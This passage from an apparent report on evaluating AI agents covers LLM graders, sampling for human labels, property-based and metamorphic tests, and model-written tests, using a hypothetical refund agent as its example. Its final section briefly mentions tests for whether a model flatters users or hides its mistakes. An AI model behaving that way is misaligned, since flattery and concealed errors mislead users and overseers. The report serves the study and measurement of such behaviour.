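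Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised grader. They also note that companies often deploy weaker models to save money, and that a stronger model can grade those.

Giving the grader a reference answer or a tool could have the same effect. They did not test this, but the same reasoning applies. A grader that can query the payments database can check whether the agent sent the money instead of guessing. Reference answers are less convenient, because the method needs a random sample of real conversations, and nobody has written reference answers for those. Writing one takes about as much judgement as labelling the conversation. A database query works on any conversation without extra human work.

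When failures are rare, a check with no false alarms saves a share of labels roughly equal to its sensitivity. If a check caught only 36% of the refund agent's failures, like the database check in CXBench, but never raised a false alarm, it would save about 36% of the labels. That is nearly three times as many as the grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would save. Strict invariants can therefore be worth using even when they miss most failures.

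A team can also use human labels to improve the grader. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) used individual human ratings to train a small adjustment to a grader's internal activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. On benchmarks where people gave ratings on an ordered scale, the average rank correlation between a 7-billion-parameter grader's scores and the combined human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.58. If the squared-correlation rule held for rank correlations, the share of labels saved would rise from about 20% to 34%. The team would have to subtract the labels used for training from this saving, though the same training labels could serve many evaluations.

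### Choosing which outputs people label

The halving theorem assumes that people label a random sample. A team can also use the grader's scores to choose which outputs people read, and this may be the better use of the scores.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of gain in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three datasets of human preferences between responses and a fourth covering 19 question-answering systems, in which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Because every item already had a human label, the researchers could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them according to some rule, and compare the resulting estimate with the true average.

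Their reference method is stratified sampling with ten bins of grader scores, where people label a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size. The grader's scores determine the bins but don't enter the estimate. On the preference datasets, sampling without the bins gave mean squared errors 7% to 62% higher, and for one question-answering system the error was almost three times as high. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction, with coefficients calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%.

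The gains overlap because both methods use the same information. Sampling by score ensures that the labelled outputs have the same mix of high and low scores as the full set, and prediction-powered inference adjusts for any mismatch afterwards. For a grader that only passes or flags, the savings are the same in large samples, so proportional sampling would save the refund team the same 13% without estimating λ.

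Labelling some groups more heavily than their size warrants can reduce the number of labels needed by well over a factor of two. Suppose the team labels 410 conversations that the grader flagged and 590 that it passed, and weights the results by how common each group is. By the standard formula for stratified samples, these 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 3,700 random ones. But the 590 passed conversations would contain less than one bad conversation on average. Reviewers would often find none, and in that case, by the rule of three, up to 0.5% of passed conversations could still be bad. The failures that the grader misses therefore remain the main obstacle to a low upper bound on the failure rate.

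Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling could also backfire. They gave more labels to the bins where the grader's probabilities suggested that human verdicts would vary most. Across the 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader gave the answers in its top bin a probability of nearly 100% of being good, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five. People judged only 77% of those answers to be good. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling. A team looking for rare failures has particular reason to keep reading outputs to which the grader assigns a very high probability of being good.

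### Working with bounds on the grader's errors

Sometimes a team knows only a range for the grader's error rates. If specificity is between 94% and 96% and sensitivity is at least 80%, a flagged rate of 5.85% is compatible with any failure rate from zero to 2.4%. If the team knows only that sensitivity is at least 80%, the failure rate could be as high as 7.3% (5.85/0.8). These bounds need no new labels, but they are wide, and someone has to justify the ranges.

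*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines human labels with bounds on the grader's error rates. The method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping the error rates within set intervals. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing implausible estimates of those error rates. Compared with other methods, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate bounds for outputs on which the grader was more or less confident. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, the intervals come from the same human labels and are 75% credible intervals, so they will fairly often exclude the true error rate. The method accepts some bias to reduce noise, which is reasonable for estimating a failure rate but less so for guaranteeing that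 the rate is low.

A guarantee requires a test that rarely approves a system whose failure rate is too high. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the highest acceptable failure rate into the share of conversations the grader would flag at that rate, then subtract a margin for uncertainty about the grader. If the refund agent may fail in at most 2% of conversations, that share is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7%. With 1,000 calibration labels the margin is about 1.2 points, so the agent passes only if the grader flags less than 5.5%. The grader flags 5.85%, so the agent fails the test even though its true failure rate is 1%. If the team had used the human labels alone and found 10 bad conversations among the 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1.7%, and the agent would have passed.

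A more accurate grader would reverse this result, and Feng and colleagues give a formula for how accurate it has to be. In their experiments, which included detecting toxic comments and judging the safety of responses, the test beat human labels alone when the grader was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Both did much worse than a hypothetical test given the grader's exact error rates, so much of the shortfall comes from having to estimate those rates. Their guarantee is approximate, and its error shrinks as the numbers of labelled good and bad outputs grow. They warn that it may be less accurate for rare failures, and in the refund example the estimate of sensitivity would be based on about ten bad conversations.

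## Experiments on invariants in code and in language-model output

A program can check an invariant on thousands of runs at almost no cost, but the check is useful only if real faults break the invariant. Ordinary code is the easiest place to measure how often that happens, because researchers can plant faults in it and count how many the tests catch. Some of this evidence applies directly to AI systems, since the refund agent's tools, such as the function that sends a payment, are ordinary code.

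### Planted faults in Python programs

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for property-based testing. A developer writes a property and describes the permitted inputs. Hypothesis then generates inputs, 100 by default, and if one breaks the property, it looks for a smaller, more readable input that also breaks it.

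Ravi and Coblenz used mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test. Unit tests are the usual kind of test, in which a developer picks the inputs and writes down the expected results.

In a further experiment on the number of inputs, 76% of the planted faults that were found turned up within the first 20 inputs. A fault that makes the program fail on about 3.4% of inputs has an even chance of turning up within 20, so most of these faults probably caused fairly common failures. A team looking for faults like these would gain more from writing another property than from running an old one on thousands more inputs. Putting a low upper bound on the failure rate still takes thousands of inputs, by the rule of three.

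Some very simple property-based tests, which look for exceptions, check types or check that an item is in a collection, found over 19 times as many planted faults as other property-based tests. The kind of fault planted may partly explain this, because a small random edit to a program can easily make it crash or return the wrong kind of value. In the refund agent's payment code, a type check would catch a function that returns text instead of a number, but it would accept a refund of $540.40 for a $54.04 bottle.

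### What a count per test leaves out

The factor of 50 is an advantage per test. A property-based test runs about a hundred inputs where a unit test may run one, so its advantage per input could be small or nil. That hardly matters to a team, because computers run the inputs. The time it takes to write the tests matters more, and the advantage per hour of work may not be 50-fold.

De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, classified 367 property-based tests, drawn at random from the 7,612 they had found in 244 projects. The median test had only 14 lines. But when they read 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 37% were about generating the inputs, often for data with several connected parts, such as an order with items, discounts and payments. Hypothesis has a tool that writes tests from templates. Of 203 real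 tests of kinds the tool supports in principle, it could fully produce only 37, and another 61 needed adapting by hand.

Suppose a unit test takes five minutes to write and a property-based test takes an hour. The property-based test's 50-fold advantage would then shrink to about fourfold per hour of work, which is still a good return. These times are invented, but by the same arithmetic the advantage would disappear only if a property-based test took about 50 times as long to write as a unit test.

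The amount of code a test runs also matters, because a test that runs more code can catch more planted faults. In *The Hypothesis Corpus*, a dataset from the Hypothesis project, property-based tests run around 30 lines of the user's code on average, and some run whole programs. The average number of faults caught per test also hides overlap. If ten tests all catch the same 50 faults, the average is 50, although nine of the tests add nothing.

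The choice of projects probably also favours property-based tests, because all of these programs already used Hypothesis, and developers are likely to write such tests where they can think of a good property. About 30% of the tests that de Oliveira and colleagues classified compared the code with a trusted implementation of the same function, which most new code doesn't have. So the factor of 50 is good evidence for writing properties where good ones are easy to think of, but much weaker evidence for other code.

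### Models that write the properties

If thinking of properties is the hard part, a language model could do it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent for this using Claude Opus 4.1. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties that the code is meant to have, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is at fault, then writes a bug report or revises the test.

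They ran it on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it wrote 984 reports. One was about a function in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, that draws random samples from a distribution with no negative values. Rounding errors sometimes made the function return negative numbers, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a patch.

Maaz and colleagues had a model score all the reports, set aside the lowest-scoring fifth and reviewed 50 of the rest to see how many were right. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that even people who can read the code find it hard to decide what counts as a bug.

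The model fees came to $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug if 56% of all 984 reports were valid. That percentage is a little optimistic, since nobody sampled the worst-scoring fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, the fees would be about $12.40 per valid bug. Both figures are small compared with the cost of having an engineer read about three reports to find one worth sending on.

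In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten harder programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. For six of the ten, the tests had to supply text in a special language, such as a database query or a C program. The agent did everything except write the connecting code to run these programs, which people wrote with a model's help in about 30 minutes for each of three groups of programs.

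The first experiment compared the agent with a simpler method, in which a model writes tests from the documentation without running them. Each method was used to write tests for 300 features, at about $2.20 per feature. The simpler method's tests produced 1,298 distinct failures and the agent's produced 627. Two researchers independently judged 30 failures from each method and found that 4 of the simpler method's failures and 9 of the agent's were real bugs. The samples are too small to show that the agent was better, but they show that most raw failures were false alarms.

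In the second experiment, the researchers searched 742 features for new bugs. A model discarded the failures it classified as false alarms and merged the others into candidate bugs. The researchers reported a candidate to the program's maintainers only after reading and reproducing it. Of the 180 reports they filed, 44 duplicated bugs that other people had reported. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three, and 68 are awaiting a verdict.

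The duplicates are real bugs, so they count as evidence of the agent's accuracy. But the model could have read about them in training, so Naziri and colleagues counted a known bug only if its first public report came after the model's training data ended.

Taken together, the two studies show how much the share of real bugs depends on the filtering that came first:

| What people judged | Real bugs | Study |
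|---|---|---|
| Raw failures of tests that the model never ran | 4 of 30 (13%) | Naziri and colleagues |
| Raw failures of the agent's tests | 9 of 30 (30%) | Naziri and colleagues |
| The agent's own bug reports, without the lowest-scoring fifth | 28 of 50 (56%) | Maaz and colleagues |
| The 21 reports that a model scored highest | 18 of 21 (86%) | Maaz and colleagues |
| Reports that people read and reproduced before filing | 109 of 112 decided (97%) | Naziri and colleagues |

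The rows differ in programs, models and judges, so comparisons between them are only rough. Still, a team that lets a model write its invariants will probably spend its time reading test failures. A low rejection rate from maintainers is due as much to the people who filtered the reports as to the tests.

Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks the result. Tests for exceptions and types did well on the planted faults, by contrast. Developers have probably already fixed most of the easy crashes in mature programs, and anyone who judges properties by planted faults alone may choose too many crude ones.

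Older tools are better at finding crashes. A compiler fuzzer found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang in 12 hours. The agent's tests found four, none of which the fuzzer had found. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that the fuzzer supplies the inputs and a model supplies the properties.

### Failures that the inputs avoid

Even a good property catches nothing if the test never generates an input that violates it. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both property-based tests and ordinary example-based tests for 16 short programs with known bugs in unusual cases. Each kind of test exposed the bug in 11 programs, nine of which were the same, so the two kinds together caught 13. Sixteen programs are too few to say which kind is better in general.

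In one program, the bug affected only zero and negative numbers. The model had set Hypothesis to generate numbers from 1 upwards, so the property-based tests missed it. The worked examples included 0, −1 and −7 and caught it. In another program, the bug was slowness on large inputs. The property-based tests went up to 100 and caught it, but the worked examples stopped at 35 and did not.

The property-based tests needed less correction. The researchers removed 7 of 146 because they were wrong, compared with 48 of 468 worked examples. It is often easier to write a statement that is true of every result than to work out one particular result. The property-based tests also caught bugs in just as many programs as the worked examples, with about a third as many tests to check.

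Tests can also discard the inputs that expose a failure. One of the agent's tests for PostgreSQL discards any query that the database rejects, because the query might be invalid. The test therefore can't detect when the database rejects a valid query. Tests of the refund agent could easily have the same flaw. If a test generates 10,000 return requests but checks only the conversations that end in a refund, it will miss every customer whom the agent wrongly turned away.

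In a more worrying example, from PyTorch, the agent called a function with no dimensions to rearrange, found a failure and reported it. The final version of its test no longer generates such calls, so a team that kept the test but lost the report would see no sign of the failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend that such agents record the inputs they exclude.

Any bound from the rule of three covers only the inputs that a test can generate and doesn't discard, so someone has to check what those inputs are. According to *Tyche*, a design for software that displays generated inputs, developers need "nontrivial effort" to understand how well the inputs exercise a program. This work is easy to overlook when estimating the effort an invariant takes, because people have little reason to look at a test that passes.

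### Metamorphic relations on language tasks

Properties of a single answer are harder to write for language-model output, so most experiments compare answers instead. In the largest, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that set out usable relations, and collected 191 different relations for 24 language tasks. Most of these relations require the answer to stay the same after a change to the input, such as an added typing error or irrelevant sentence. Others require the answer to change, for example after a negation is added.

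They implemented 36 of the relations in a tool and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two things in a text. The tool made the simple changes with ordinary code and used a language model for the others, such as paraphrases. They ran about 560,000 tests on three models, which were versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 from 2023 and 2024.

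*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the tool, gives an example with GPT-4o. The model was given a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. It was asked what features glaciers form, which the passage does not answer, and it correctly replied "unknown". When the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The tool had no correct answer to check against, but it reported a violation because the two answers differed.

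On average, 18% of the tests in the main experiment ended in a violation. The rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations, and across models from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. These rates are out of date, since all three models are far behind current ones. The more lasting results concern which violations were real and which errors the relations missed.

Three of the researchers divided up 967 violations (the paper's introduction gives 937) and judged them by hand. They found that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the combination of relation and task.

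The most common cause was a change to the input that did too much or too little. In one test, the tool was supposed to misspell a word and changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" A wrong answer to a question that garbled is not really a failure of the model. Replacing words with synonyms caused trouble when the task was to rate how positive a text is, because "superb" is stronger praise than "great".

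Most of the other false alarms arose from how the tool compared answers. It measured how similar two answers were in meaning and treated them as equivalent above a threshold. It sometimes failed to recognise that two answers both meant "I don't know", which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. When the task was to name the relationship between Charles I and Charles II, it flagged "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although both are right.

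A better model could write better paraphrases, and a better comparison would recognise more equivalent answers. But false alarms become a bigger problem as the system under test improves. If 18% of tests end in a violation and 38% of those violations are false alarms, roughly 7% of all tests produce a false alarm. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled every combination of model, task and relation equally, however many violations each had. Suppose the refund agent is really inconsistent on only 1% of paraphrased requests, and the 7% stays the same. Then 10,000 pairs of requests would give 100 real violations and 700 false ones. Reading all 800 would take someone 27 hours at two minutes each, and only one in eight would be real.

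Repeating the tests doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran the test behind each of 99,099 violations nine times. In 62% of cases the relation failed in more than half of the ten runs, so most violations were not flukes. But 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed all ten times. Among false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% failed every time, because the bad input stayed the same.

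### Wrong answers that agree with each other

Cho and colleagues also had the correct answers to the original questions, so they could see how often the relations caught a wrong answer. The shares below are percentages of all tests and add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

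The original answer was wrong in 37% of tests, but only 10% of tests had both a wrong original answer and a violated relation. Checking the relations therefore detected only about 27% of the wrong answers. For the wrong answers it missed, the model had usually given a similar wrong answer to both versions.

The 11% in the lower left is the paper's main evidence that relations add something to labelled tests. The figure is a share of all tests, and some of these violations must be false alarms, although the introduction describes it as failures that labelled tests missed. The labels also covered only the original question. If a paraphrase should have the same answer, a team can grade it with the original's label, and would catch many of these failures that way. The main advantage of a relation is that it works on the far larger number of inputs that nobody has labelled.

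A simple calculation shows which errors a relation can catch. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses a fraction p of valid returns, at random, whatever the wording. Two paraphrases of a request get different results when the agent refuses exactly one of them, which has probability

2p(1 − p).

For p = 1% this is 1.98%. The chance that the agent refuses at least one of the two is 1.99%, so the relation catches nearly every pair with an error in it. But if the agent has misread the policy and refuses every return of an item bought with a gift card, it refuses both paraphrases every time and the relation never fails. Paraphrase tests therefore detect erratic behaviour well but give almost no evidence about consistent misunderstandings. A misunderstanding of the policy is probably more harmful, since it affects every customer in the same position.

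A relation that raises some false alarms can still be useful for comparing versions of an agent, as long as the rate of false alarms stays about the same. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations specific to the system, running them whenever the agent's model or instructions change, and watching for a shift in the violation rate. A rise in that rate from 8% to 12% would be worth investigating even if most of the original 8% were false alarms.

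### Exact and fuzzy invariants

In ordinary software an invariant is usually exact. Cho and colleagues give the example that x² = (−x)² for every number. A program can compute −x without judgement and compare the two squares digit by digit, so a violation means either the program or the rule is wrong. For language models, an invariant such as "a paraphrase should get an equivalent answer" is less exact, because testing it requires one program to classify texts as paraphrases and another to classify answers as equivalent.

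The refund agent allows both kinds, and some in between:

| Invariant | What the test changes | What it compares | Why it could raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the amount paid | Nothing | Two amounts in the database | The rule is wrong |
| An unrelated old order on the account does not change the refund | One record in the database | Two amounts | The rule is wrong |
| A paraphrased request gets the same refund | The customer's wording | Two amounts | The rule is wrong, or the paraphrase changed the meaning |
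| A paraphrased request gets an equivalent explanation | The customer's wording | Two texts | Any of these, or the comparison misjudged the texts |

The experiments support the distinction between the last two rows. When the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it picked one of three fixed answers, and Cho and colleagues found that comparing those answers caused no false alarms. Almost all the false alarms that did occur came from the changes to the input. A team can get the same benefit by comparing the agent's actions instead of its text.

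Exact rules can still be wrong. Suppose the shop also refunds $4.99 of postage, so a customer gets $59.03 back for the bottle. A rule that compares refunds with the price of the item would flag every such refund. These alarms all have the same cause, so they stop once an engineer adds postage to the amount paid. By contrast, if 300 paraphrases each shift the meaning differently, someone has to read all 300, and the next batch will bring more. The effort for an exact invariant therefore goes mostly into writing and correcting the rule, while the effort for a fuzzy one grows with the number of tests.

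Randomness also affects them differently. If the agent pays out too much even once in 1,000 runs, it has broken the rule, and the team doesn't need to repeat the run to confirm it. If it gives two customers different refunds, that is also a fault, but the cause might be the wording of their requests or might be chance. The remedy depends on the cause, so the team has to run each request several times to find out which it is.

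An exact rule can be checked only if there is a way to observe whether it holds. Naziri and colleagues call this *observability*, and found that some documented properties were hard to check without it. One of their ten programs, the job scheduler cronie, reads a file in which some lines are settings and others are jobs. The manual explains which is which, but the program's output doesn't show how it read a given line. The agent got around this by writing a file with 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, and then adding the line being tested. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting.

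AI agents have the same problem when too little is recorded. "Never open another customer's order" is an exact rule, but opening an order leaves the database unchanged, so a check of the final state can't detect a violation. The team needs a log of every tool call, which also lets it check the sequence of events, such as whether the agent verified the customer's identity before looking anything up. Such checks matter because, as CXBench showed, agents often break requirements before reaching the right final state.

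Other rules are ambiguous however good the log is. Whether an agent has followed the rule "Obtain the customer's explicit consent before processing a return" can depend on whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent. A team can make the rule exact by changing the product, for example by having the customer press a button that writes to the log. The team only has to make this change once, and then it doesn't have to read conversations to check for consent.

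### Requirements nobody wrote down

A test can check an invariant only if a person or a model has thought of it. The models in these studies mostly took their invariants from existing text. Naziri and colleagues had a model trace 500 of the agent's tests to their sources. It found the property stated in documentation for 78% of tests and in code for 14%, and found no source for about 5%. A second model agreed on the type of source for three quarters of the tests it checked, so the exact shares are uncertain, but it is clear enough that most of the properties came from existing text.

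A property taken from code can include a mistake in that code. Naziri and colleagues tested two programs that serve language models to users, and 38% of the properties came from code. Properties taken from documentation depend less on the code, but they miss whatever the documentation leaves out.

Sometimes the missing text causes a false alarm. Maaz and colleagues' agent found that LookupDict, a class in a popular Python library, did not behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, although its name and code suggested that it should. When someone made the same complaint in 2022, the maintainer replied that the class was never meant to behave like one. The agent also reported a function that gave dates for Easter that were not Sundays. The maintainers said this was intended because the function used a different calendar, but they agreed that it was confusing. In both cases a person could settle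 the matter quickly because a failed test had drawn attention to it.

If no test fails because a requirement is missing, nobody asks about the requirement. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the bottle leaked boiling water and burned a child's hand. The agent checks the order, follows the policy and refunds exactly $54.04. This breaks none of the shop's invariants, because nobody wrote one about reporting dangerous products. Running another million conversations against the same rules would not reveal the problem, nor would paraphrasing the complaint, because the agent would give the same refund.

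Mutation testing can't reveal this fault either, because engineers plant faults by changing existing code, and the code for reporting an injury doesn't exist. A test suite could catch every planted fault in the refund tools and still miss the agent's failure to report the burned hand. Once someone has read that conversation, it is easy to write a rule that the agent must open a safety report if the customer mentions an injury. Code can check exactly whether the report exists, but recognising every way a customer might describe an injury remains a fuzzy problem.

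## Experiments on large sets of generated tests

A team that can't think of every rule may hope that enough tests will find the faults anyway. A language model can now write thousands of tests in an afternoon. Whether the extra tests find anything depends on how many of them could detect a given fault. Researchers were studying this question long before language models wrote tests.

### Coverage and the number of tests

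*Code coverage* is the share of a program's code that its tests run. Developers often use it to judge whether they have tested enough, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked how good a guide coverage is. They drew 31,000 random subsets, of 3 to 3,000 tests each, from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs. Then they used mutation testing to count how many planted faults each subset caught.

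Across subsets of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and faults caught was between 0.81 and 0.95 for the simplest kind of coverage. But larger subsets both run more code and catch more faults, and when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better.

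Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). Developers add each test for a reason, such as reaching untested code, rather than picking tests at random until they reach a fixed number. Coverage and test suite size therefore grow together, and a correlation can't separate their effects on fault detection. The 2014 result is a good reason not to treat 90% coverage as proof of a strong test suite, but it doesn't show that writing tests for untested code is a waste of time.

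Chen and colleagues also give a formula that helps explain when more tests find more faults. Suppose that K of the N tests in a pool detect a particular fault. A random selection of n tests then contains at least one of them with a probability of roughly

1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ.

In a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 detected one fault in the Closure compiler, so a random tenth of the pool had a 91% chance of catching it. But about 30% of the 231 real faults in the data were detected by only one test, and a random tenth of the pool had a 10% chance of catching each of those. Even the whole pool can miss a fault, either because no input reaches it or because the tests that do reach it expect the wrong result.

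### Many inputs and a checked solution

EvalPlus, a tool from 2023, dealt with the first of these problems. At the time, many researchers compared models' programming ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. Many wrong programs passed these tests, including one by ChatGPT that was supposed to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. Its last step could lose the order, but it passed every original test.

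In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used EvalPlus to raise the average number of tests per problem to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each problem, and an ordinary program then made small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For each input, EvalPlus compared the output of the program under test with that of a reference solution.

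Nearly all of the 26 models tested scored lower. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use EvalPlus. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), for example, uses it to raise the number of tests per problem in another benchmark, MBPP, from 3 to 105.

The reference solutions supplied the expected results for HumanEval, about 125,000 in all, so nobody had to write them by hand. This worked only because people had checked those solutions. Eighteen of the 164 that came with HumanEval were defective. One rejected every date on the 31st of a month because it lacked a pair of brackets. If the researchers had kept it, each new test with such a date would have marked a correct program as wrong. They rewrote and tested all 164 solutions, and for 83 problems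 they also wrote conditions to exclude invalid inputs.

The refund agent's team could similarly write a short, carefully reviewed function that calculates the right refund from an order and the returns policy, then use it to check the agent on any number of generated orders. The function would not help judge whether the agent explained the refund properly.

Most of the 764 tests turned out to be redundant. Liu and colleagues tried to find a small selection that was nearly as good, using several criteria, and scored GPT-4 on each selection:

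| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected to keep the same coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected to catch the same planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Selected by all three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All tests | 764 | 76.2% |

About 16 tests per problem produced 85% of the fall in GPT-4's score. Other models' mistakes were a much better guide to useful tests than coverage was. The researchers still had to generate the full set and run it on many wrong programs before they could select these tests. A team with a record of how earlier versions of its agent failed could use that record to select tests in the same way, and would then have far fewer to maintain.

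### Tests that accept the fault

Most code has no reference solution, so a model that writes tests often takes the expected results from the code itself. This seems reasonable for *regression tests*, which record what a program does now so that developers notice if a later change alters it. But if the program has a fault, the test may record the fault as correct behaviour.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three widely used Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted 60,780 small faults in and around the changed code. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but a model-written test could detect. For each of these, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code, but not the correct version, and up to six turns to write a regression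 test that passed and ran the changed lines.

They ran the resulting 16,416 tests on both the faulty and the correct code. The three libraries together give these shares:

| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code | 52% (can't tell them apart) | 15% (accepts the fault) |
| Fails on the faulty code | 4% (reveals the fault) | 29% (fails on both) |

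In all, 44% of the tests failed on correct code. Most of these ran normally before failing, and only a few couldn't load.

The usual test-writing tools make matters worse because they keep only the tests that pass on the code they were written for, which are those in the top row of the table. The researchers kept the failing tests only to count them, but a team using such a tool would have discarded every test that revealed a fault, and more than a fifth of the tests it kept would have accepted a fault.

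In one example from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so the function crashed when called with its default settings. The model wrote a test that expects the crash. A reader would probably have been suspicious of that test, and depending on the library, 37% to 57% of the tests that accepted a fault expected an error of some kind. The rest would be harder to spot because they expect a wrong value that may look plausible.

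Most of these tests also keep passing on the faulty code as the libraries change. Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and their tests through later changes to the libraries, for a median of four to nine months. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed despite the fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. When a developer finds the fault and corrects it, the generated test fails, and someone has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

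The 15% figure applies only to code that already contains a fault of this kind. If one change in 20 contained such a fault, fewer than 1% of all generated tests would accept one. The faults were small artificial edits, and a stronger model might detect more of them. But a tool that discards failing tests would still discard the stronger model's best ones.

The refund agent's team would make the same mistake if it saved the agent's current decisions as expected results. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses every return of an item bought with a gift card. If the team saves 5,000 conversations about such returns, all 5,000 tests will expect a refusal. They will pass every night until someone corrects the agent, and then they will all fail.

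### Tests written from a description

A model can instead take the expected results from a description of what the program should do. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared the two approaches. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write programs for problems from three benchmarks. For each problem they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The models then wrote tests, and a test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

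Tests that a model wrote from the problem description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When it wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, they detected about 14%. Giving the model both the description and the code improved on the code alone by only 1.9 percentage points. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing it the code.

Writing more tests didn't make up for the harm done by seeing the code. When the researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code and had it check and revise its own tests, it produced 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone. The larger set had slightly higher coverage, but its fault detection rate was 7.6 percentage points lower. Tests written with the code in view often used inputs on which the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs, in many cases at least as often as tests written from the description.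 But they more often had the wrong expected result.

Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. A model that misreads a description when writing a program may misread it the same way when writing the tests. The problems were also short and came with a written description, which much real software lacks. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) came closer to ordinary work by using ten real bugs from a Java library. A person turned each bug fix into a business requirement, and five models then wrote checks from the requirement without seeing the code. The checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test, but their accuracy varied widely across bugs and models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) reports that expected results based on a written specification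 improved fault detection, but that people still had to check them.

For the refund agent, this means giving the test-writing model the returns policy in a fresh session, without the agent's instructions or past answers. A person who knows the policy should then check a sample of the expected results. If 5 of the first 50 are wrong, a set of 10,000 tests probably contains about 1,000 wrong ones, and correcting the policy text or the test-writing model's instructions would be quicker than reading all 10,000.

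### Tests of behaviour

Tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters users or hides its mistakes, rarely have a reference solution. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had models write such tests as questions with fixed answers. They produced 154 sets of questions, labelled with the answer that would show the behaviour. Paid workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. When the labels were correct, a simple program could grade the answers by comparing them with the labels.

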